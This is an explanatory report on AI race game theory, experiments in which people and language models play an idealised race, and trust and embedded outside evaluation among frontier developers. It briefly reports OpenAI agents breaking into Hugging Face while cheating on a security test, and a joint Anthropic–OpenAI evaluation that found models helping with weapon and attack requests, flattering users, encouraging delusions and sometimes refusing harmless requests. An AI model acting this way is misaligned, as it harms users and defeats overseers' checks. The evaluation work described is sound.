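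In a very long race, earnings from each round matter more than the prize. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no detection, two unsafe firms do better than two safe ones if the risk of a setback is below 50%. But firms that copy their rival's last move allow safety to spread at any risk above 25%. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking when the risk is between 25% and 50%. This advice depends on their odd assumption that a copying firm that has turned unsafe faces no risk of a setback. If it faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50% and the range would disappear.

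Frontier developers are few and plan carefully, so they may not behave like the population of imitators that evolutionary models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers weak support for these models. In its laboratory race, a fitted evolutionary model matches the fall in unsafe choices at the highest level of private risk, but the experiment's estimate of that fall is imprecise.

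### Slowing unsafe rivals or helping safe ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add safe firms that punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. A firm might report a rival to the authorities or the media, or refuse to share knowledge with it. Doing so also slows the firm itself. If both lose the same amount of speed, δ, punishing firms are likelier to replace unsafe ones than the reverse when, approximately,

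*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2δ).

With *s* = 1.5, a δ of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to 71%. A δ of 1.5 stops the race and lowers the threshold to 33%, which covers the whole dilemma. Punishment can work even when it harms the punisher this much, because a safe firm was going to lose the prize to its unsafe rival anyway. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

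Very efficient punishment can do harm when the risk is low. If it slows an unsafe firm from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, and the punisher only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher becomes the faster of the two. Punishing firms then win races and become more common, even where everyone would gain from taking more risk.

A safe firm can instead reward another safe firm by speeding it up. If the reward adds *g* to the recipient's speed and takes *h* from the giver's, the threshold is 1 − (1 + *g* − *h*)/(3*s*). With *g* = 3 and *h* = 1.5, it falls to 44%. Firms that give rewards stay rare, because a safe firm does better by accepting them and giving none. But they replace unsafe firms and are then replaced by ordinary safe ones.

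Within the dilemma range, penalties usually reduce unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they are large and add much more speed than they take away. Rewards also don't discourage risk-taking in low-risk races, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They favour penalties for technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft and medical products. However, the reward in this model is extra speed, and safe firms carry no risk however fast they go. In Gan's model, faster capability research itself raises the hazard, so such a reward could make matters worse.

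### Promises with a penalty for cheating

Penalties can be limited to firms that break a safety promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can promise each other to be safe before they race. If both promise and one cheats, the other firm or an outside institution slows the cheater down. A firm that refuses to promise can be openly unsafe without punishment, but a rival that was willing to promise then races unsafely too.

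This removes a careful firm's exposure. In the units used above, two committed firms get 1 each. When a committed firm faces a refuser, each gets *s*(1 − *p*), the same as two refusers would. If the agreement costs little, commitment is the better strategy at any risk above 1 − 1/*s*, so the dilemma disappears. In the simulations, firms that openly take risks prevail when the risk is low, committed firms that punish cheats prevail when it is intermediate, and firms that are safe without any agreement prevail when it is high.

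The sanction has to be effective, however. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms promise safety and break their word. Firms also have to know before the race who has promised, and be able to recognise cheating. The White House Accord has no comparable sanction. Han and colleagues study only pairs of firms. If a promise among five developers lapsed whenever any of them refused, a single firm could release the other four.

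### When some firms have more influence

Firms do not all compete with one another, and some have more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models up to about a thousand firms in networks where each firm competes with its neighbours and copies them. Arranging the firms in a regular grid makes almost no difference. If a few firms have very many links, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in the dilemma range, though it doesn't disappear.

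Well-connected firms earn more because they compete in more races, so their neighbours copy them. Dividing each firm's winnings by its number of links largely removes the benefit. Making a small minority of the best-connected firms permanently safe moves many others towards safety and only slightly reduces risk-taking in low-risk races. In a very long race, one permanently safe firm in a thousand usually converts all the rest, even where some risk-taking would be better.

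Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and nearly all of them compete with one another, so Cimpeanu and colleagues' results probably apply better to the many companies that build products on those models.

### Customers who check

Customers can punish an unsafe developer by leaving, but they first have to find out that it is unsafe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer over many rounds, where each check of the developer's conduct lowers their payoff. The paper defines trust as checking less often.

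Suppose a developer earns 4 a round from a user, safety costs it 1 a round, and the relationship can last ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3 a round. An unsafe one averages 0.4 over the ten rounds if its user checks after the first and leaves, so safety is more profitable even without a fine. But once every developer is safe, users save money by not checking, and an unsafe developer can then keep its users and earn 4 a round. A fine of more than 1 a round would make safety more profitable even when users don't check.

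Bashir and colleagues find that safe products are widely adopted only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check products occasionally. Otherwise, users either avoid AI or widely adopt unsafe products. Regulators also need a reason to do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models two ways to make developers safer. Governments can reward effective regulators, which works as long as AI is not too risky for users, or users can trust AI only where regulators are effective.

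### Who pays when one company builds on another's model

Many businesses buy AI from a frontier developer and adapt it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Only the agencies bear the cost of such accidents. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over fees. Each agency then decides how much training to add.

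If an agency collects *k* training examples and the provider has collected *n*, the agency's total safety is *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to travel. Each agency has a target and adds only what is missing. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 3,600 examples, they count as 60 and the agency adds 40. If it collects 6,400, they count as 80 and the agency adds 20. The agencies free-ride on the provider, but total safety never falls. Once the provider has collected 10,000 examples, the agencies add nothing and any further examples from the provider raise the total.

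Competition between the agencies can increase safety here, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals. With ten agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs that halve when safety doubles, each agency aims for twice the safety that would maximise the industry's joint profit. But stronger competition reduces profits and can lower total safety.

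The provider gains from safety only through its fees. Suppose bargaining gives it half of what each agency gains from using the model. With a subscription fee, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still do some of their own. If it charges for each token (a small piece of text) the model processes instead, this falls to about a sixth, because the charge discourages use. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates separately, so they face a collective action problem too.

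A minimum safety standard for the agencies' chatbots raises total safety only if it is higher than the agencies' own target. Fines for accidents also raise total safety, but both measures reduce profits, and very strict rules could drive the provider or its customers out of the market. Subsidies avoid this at public expense. They work best when paid to the agencies if the agencies still do their own safety training, and to the provider if they don't.

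### Do customers already pay for safety?

In Tsoy's model, customers partly make safety pay, because a safer AI model commands a higher fee. But Tsoy's model contains no data on what businesses pay, excludes catastrophic risk, and assumes that safety affects profits through current sales. In Han and colleagues' short race, losing customers doesn't deter a developer from neglecting safety if it expects to win a much larger prize later.

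Lawsuits put some pressure on developers to prevent ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign that the major developers are "judgment-proof", or too poor to pay the damages a court might award. This finding is less reassuring for a catastrophe too large to insure. The paper also argues that developers are unlikely to be liable for some harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it would be hard to show which system caused them. Businesses therefore have reason to pay mainly for protection against failures they would notice and bear themselves.

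Some safety work creates no dilemma because it also improves the product. For example, a chatbot that stops inventing cancellation rules is safer and more useful to a travel agency. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, but AI researchers recognise an "alignment tax", a loss of performance caused by such training.

In the evolutionary race, the dilemma disappears if a safe firm is as fast as an unsafe one, because the unsafe firm then risks a setback for almost no gain. But if safety slows a firm even slightly, its unsafe rival finishes first and takes the entire prize, and unsafe development can spread even when the risk of a setback is as high as about 67%. Spending a month testing whether a coding assistant could help someone build a weapon causes that kind of delay without making the assistant better at writing code.

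## What do players do in AI race experiments?

Race models assume that players either work out their best reply or copy whoever is doing well. Researchers can test this assumption by paying people to play. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the evolutionary race model into a game for pairs of strangers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

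### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing one competitor for "technological supremacy". They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of £2 per 100 points, up to £5.

In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. They also earn points:

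| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the players are tied, each gets 50.

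A winner who made unsafe choices risks a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's risk is this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafely. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafely in three rounds out of nine has a 20% risk. The loser faces no risk. After each round, both players see each other's choice, points, risk and position.

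### From a deadlock to a dilemma

Each round on its own is a deadlock, but the risk of a setback can make mutual safety better over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, which is half the prize plus 1 point a round for nine rounds. Two who are always unsafe earn 68 each if no setback occurs, so with a maximum risk of *p* they expect 68(1 − *p*). Mutual safety is therefore better when *p* is above about 13% (1 − 59/68).

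If one player is always unsafe and the other always safe, the first expects 121.6(1 − *p*) and the second 5.4. The race as a whole is then a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between 13% and 51%, and an assurance game from there up to 92%. None of the three groups played in the range of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
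|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Assurance game, trust threshold 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game, trust threshold 3% |

But players can also mix safe and unsafe rounds, which restores the incentive to take risks. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium.

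Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies and find that at 90% the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy the other's last move. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who does this finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, whereas a tie would be worth only 6.8. Losing deliberately makes sense in this game because the loser is safe, but a developer that lost to a careless rival would not be safe if the rival's system could harm everyone.

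### What people chose

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. In a 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

That eight-point difference is weak evidence that risk matters. It is statistically significant when players' averages are compared, but not when the analysis accounts for paired players' influence on each other and for age, sex and nationality. The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

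Players who calculated carefully would probably not behave the same way at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, because the payoffs favour safety much more at 90%. If both players are unsafe 56% of the time at the 90% maximum, the winner has about an even chance of losing everything. Each player's expected score at the start is then roughly 35 points, compared with 59 if both play safe.

Players' general attitude to risk did not predict who would develop unsafely either. This attitude was measured before the race by having each person pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

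The evolutionary model does no better when players strongly tend to copy successful strategies. According to Pham and colleagues, it then predicts unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the results more closely by making imitation so weak that a player would copy a strategy worth 50 points more only 62% of the time. A model with that much randomness can fit intermediate averages without explaining much about them.

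### Do people take risks because they are behind?

The clearest pattern is that people respond to their rival's last move. An unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4. A player who chooses unsafe development half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. People often behave this way in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too.

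Some of this effect may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. The effect is smaller in the type of analysis the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. For a player who has just been safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by only 1.3, and this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

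The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is clearest when both players chose safe development in the previous round. If a player who is level with their opponent has a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development in that situation, the estimates imply a 57% chance for a player one step behind and 43% for a player one step ahead. This result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.11).

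After a round in which both players were unsafe, however, a player one step behind has an estimated 45% chance of choosing unsafe development, compared with 50% for a player who is level. Position has no clear effect in a simpler analysis that assumes its effect is the same after every kind of round.

Falling behind could still affect players' choices more than these numbers suggest. Unsafe development is faster, so people who like taking risks tend to end up in front, which makes leaders look more reckless than followers. When Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. Researchers could separate the effect of falling behind from that of risk preference by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

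The experiment also cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the same technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit. They also note that their findings about rivals' moves and race position came from exploratory analysis, so they do not treat those findings as proof of cause and effect.

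### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues compared 340 of the human players with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most were small, cheap models, and each raced against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, they chose unsafe development this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
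| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but people varied much more than most of the models. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and the human players produced all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and all of Claude Opus 5's races followed one of two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing safety.

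Language models differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was 10% and the safe option when it was high, which is roughly what a player would choose based on the payoffs for fixed strategies. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the maximum risk. In a statistical model that predicts a player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. Race position accounted for 14% for people but 44% for GPT-5-nano.

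How the prompt describes a company's executive could matter more than any of this. When Pham and colleagues described the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Results from simulated companies may therefore reflect the researcher's description more than the effects of competition on real companies.

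It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They report no such test for the other models, and larger ones may well do better.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups:

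| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as rivals were added, but this is weak evidence about whether crowded races are more dangerous. Adding players also changed the payoffs, because more players split the same market. If everyone is safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-player race. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

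In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led. With an executive described as willing to take risks, it was instead unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when it led. As with people, unsafe play may have put those players in the lead. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

### Advice in a dilemma

*GT-HarmBench* tests models as advisers instead of players. Its 1,535 scenarios come from a catalogue of AI risks compiled by researchers at MIT and others. In one, a defence minister who doesn't know what a rival state will choose must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Fifteen models advised both sides, and both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts.

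Cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt, but some models cooperated less there:

| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperation in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

The stories around the payoffs seem to have strongly influenced the models' advice. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models recommended defecting 91% of the time on average.

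The researchers then added arrangements such as mediation and contracts to the scenarios and tested six models across all the games. Without these arrangements, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this to 93%, while binding contracts raised it only to 65%.

When AI models played chicken, messages between players increased mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts increased them to 38%. Models that predicted the other player would swerve often went straight. These arrangements existed only as text in the prompt, so the results show how models respond to a description of a contract or a mediator. They are relevant to frontier developers mainly if executives ask AI systems for strategic advice, and newer models may answer differently.

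### From online players to chief executives

The human experiment is closer to a company's decision, but the prize was worth only £2, and a setback cost a player a few pounds at most. A chief executive may be risking the company and the safety of people outside it. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but a larger prize could also make them hurry, as it does in Gan's model of racing firms.

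A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The only shared risk that could restrain the players was that they would tie and then fail separately. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether players would accept a slower race to protect a rival or the public. The race resembles a faulty product that ruins its maker more than a catastrophe that harms the whole industry.

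Players in the experiment were anonymous, could not talk to each other and met for only one race. Leaders of AI firms, by contrast, can make public promises, and they compete again with each new model, so breaking a promise can damage their reputation. Boards, investors and employees may also object to a risky decision. These differences could make restraint easier for firms than it was for the players.

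Other features of the game made restraint easier than it is for companies. The two options were labelled SAFE and UNSAFE, and each player saw the rival's choice and exact risk after every round. Companies disagree about what counts as unsafe, and much of their rivals' work is hidden from them.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing longer races with monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown. Comparing these races with the original game would show which measures stop one unsafe move from leading to another, but not whether a firm's board would respond in the same way.

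## Do frontier developers trust one another?

The players in the race experiments were strangers who met once. The heads of the main AI firms have worked with, funded and sued one another, so each has plenty of evidence about what the others are like.

Trusting a rival can mean expecting it to hold back, believing what it says about its own models, or believing that its motives are good. The first of these is the probability *p* in the trust threshold. A developer may think a rival's chief executive is sincere and still expect the rival to race because its investors and other competitors leave it little choice, or it may think a rival is cynical and expect it to hold back if a disaster would ruin that rival too. Only the expectation of restraint enters the payoff calculation directly, but a firm can base that expectation partly on its judgment of its rivals' honesty and motives.

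### Firms that began in distrust

OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In a May 2015 email that later became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

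Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Amodei, who ran its research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with former colleagues. He has since attributed the split to disagreement over how to build powerful AI carefully and over whether he could trust the leaders' motives. Musk started xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. Three of the five main American developers exist partly because their founders thought the wrong people controlled an earlier one. This distrust added competitors to the race, and in most of the race models, more competitors mean more risk.

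In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for "stealing a charity", his phrase for turning the non-profit he had funded into a business. He wanted up to $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to reject the claims, and the judge dismissed them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict was not evidence about OpenAI's motives. Musk announced an appeal, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". An antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained unresolved.

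The trial also made private opinions public. Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with a statement by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes text messages in which Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg apparently plotted against OpenAI. Every rival could read this evidence, though it is a poor guide to anyone's character because hostile lawyers chose it.

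A month later, a different judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had obtained its trade secrets through a former engineer. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to steal them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Altman and Amodei have quarreled in public, though not in court. In February 2026 Anthropic bought Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI was about to introduce, and Altman called the advertisements dishonest. Companies in many industries disparage each other's products and still keep agreements, but an accusation of dishonesty matters more here because a slowdown would have to rely on what each firm says about work that the others can't see.

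### What rivals already share

Frontier developers cooperate on some safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to misuse the models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

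This is useful but requires little of the members. A firm that warns others about a new way of tricking chatbots loses almost nothing and may get a similar warning in return. Members can share everything on that list without slowing their own development. The six firms did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of its own filters so that the other's tests could run. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

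*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a program built on Claude played the user and invented long, unusual situations from 250 starting prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, normally without being told which model it was judging.

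None of the models was seriously misaligned. But when their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who wanted drug recipes, improvised bombs or plans for a terrorist attack, and a simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped too, but less readily. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging a user's apparent delusions.

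OpenAI's o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best models, though it refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios. o4-mini receives the same praise in the opening summary, but it is grouped with the weaker models on misuse in the detailed findings. Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a rival's product, so its good opinion of o3 is probably the most credible result. Its criticism of GPT-4o is easier to discount, especially because a Claude model did the scoring. The two firms broadly agreed, which makes the findings more credible. According to VentureBeat, both found that reasoning models resisted attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

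The joint alignment tests by Anthropic and OpenAI gave each firm some evidence about the other's released models. They did not cover unreleased models or show how fast either firm was moving, and Anthropic's testers could not use any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to a summary in Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

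### Why an inspected promise counts for more

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, and the heads of three rival firms endorsed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed 90 minutes later. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

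A rival could learn little from any of this. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and voluntary caution looked like a way to avoid harsher rules, so a firm that intended to race had as much reason to endorse the essay as one that intended to slow down.

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move a developer's expectations:

new odds of restraint = old odds × (chance of the signal if the rival will hold back) / (chance of the signal if it will race).

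Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will hold back, so the odds are 2 to 3. It needs two thirds before it holds back itself, as in the earlier assurance game. The table uses invented but plausible figures for three signals:

| Signal | Firms that will hold back | Firms that will race | New estimate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise | 90% give it | 80% give it | 43% |
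| An inspection on the rival's terms | 90% pass | 60% pass | 50% |
| A thorough inspection | 90% pass | 20% pass | 75% |

Only the thorough inspection raises the developer's trust above its threshold. The promise hardly matters because nearly everyone makes it. A second inspection by people who see the same selected evidence would add little, since a firm that fooled the first inspectors would probably fool the second.

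A firm can also show that it is serious by giving something up, which economists call a costly signal. This works only if it costs an insincere firm more than a sincere one. Suppose a firm gains 5 if its rivals believe it. A delay costs 2 if the firm would use the time for safety tests it wants anyway, but 8 if it would otherwise have been racing. Only the sincere firm delays, so rivals can infer that a firm that delays is sincere. If a delay cost both firms 2, both would delay and rivals would learn nothing. Rivals also learn nothing if they can't tell how much the delay cost. They can't tell with Anthropic's six-week delay, because no outsider saw the original schedule.

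Letting inspectors in provides both kinds of evidence. It puts trade secrets at risk, which is a sacrifice for any firm, and the sacrifice is greater for a firm with something to hide.

An outside reviewer's approval is worth having only if the reviewer sometimes withholds it, as METR, a non-profit, has done. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of AI speeding up its own development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. According to the list of partnerships under its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on their goodwill, because a company that dislikes its findings can decline the next review.

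### How far the firms had opened up by December 2026

Outside reviewers had looked inside some of these firms before the September pledges, though their reviews were limited in scope. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR received unredacted internal documents and interviewed key employees. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

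In September Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. This happened long before any release, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

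Anthropic moved first. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later, as it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms that METR obtained at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
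|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain their effect |
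| Results by December | Assessment published on 5 November | Two reports planned |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access and reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts Accenture's arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

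OpenAI's programme is narrower than the one Altman promised. Apollo must involve OpenAI to have a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved, and it may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects to OpenAI's power to approve many of the individual researchers.

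Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an inspector. It will use its tools for examining models' internals to help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training, and its results are mainly for them. OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to a report in The Information summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

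Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied the arrangement to the White House Accord, which asks for less, and didn't mention the pledge. His reading seems fair. Even so, a team of six with four months and access to training records can find out far more than the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, who had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

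In their replies on 12 September, Musk and Hassabis did not promise to admit anyone. Their companies did sign the White House Accord, which commits them to outside auditors or evaluators but not to giving those people the same access as employees.

### What the first inspection found

METR's November assessment shows what a rival can and cannot learn from an outside inspection. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have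 told readers more.

Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate but less informative than it could have been. A competitor who learns this has reasons that no Anthropic press release could have given it, both to believe Anthropic's published figures and to read their wording closely.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is hard to avoid because the facts that best show how fast a developer is moving are often the ones that would help its competitors catch up. Rivals then have to rely on METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence, so an inspector both sides trust matters more than a complete report.

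### When suspicion makes itself true

Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of analysis that firms seek profit, but warn that "treating companies as profit-driven entities can be self-fulfilling" and that doing so can add to the problem they want to solve. They find the assumption implausible as a description of real companies, since people who care about their effect on the world run them, invest in them and work for them.

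The trust threshold shows how news coverage could start a race. If two developers each require a two-thirds chance that the other will hold back, and both estimate it at 70%, both hold back. If a run of articles about ruthless competitors lowers both estimates to 60%, both race, even though neither firm's motives have changed. Each then sees the other's racing as proof that the articles were right.

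Cynicism can also discourage firms from sending the signals that would correct it. In the delay example, a sincere firm accepted a loss of 2 because being believed by its rivals was worth 5. If rivals will dismiss any delay as a publicity stunt, the firm gains nothing by delaying and stops doing it, and its rivals take the lack of delays as confirmation that they were right to be cynical. David Sacks seemed open to such a signal when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which at least implies that slowing down would count in their favour.

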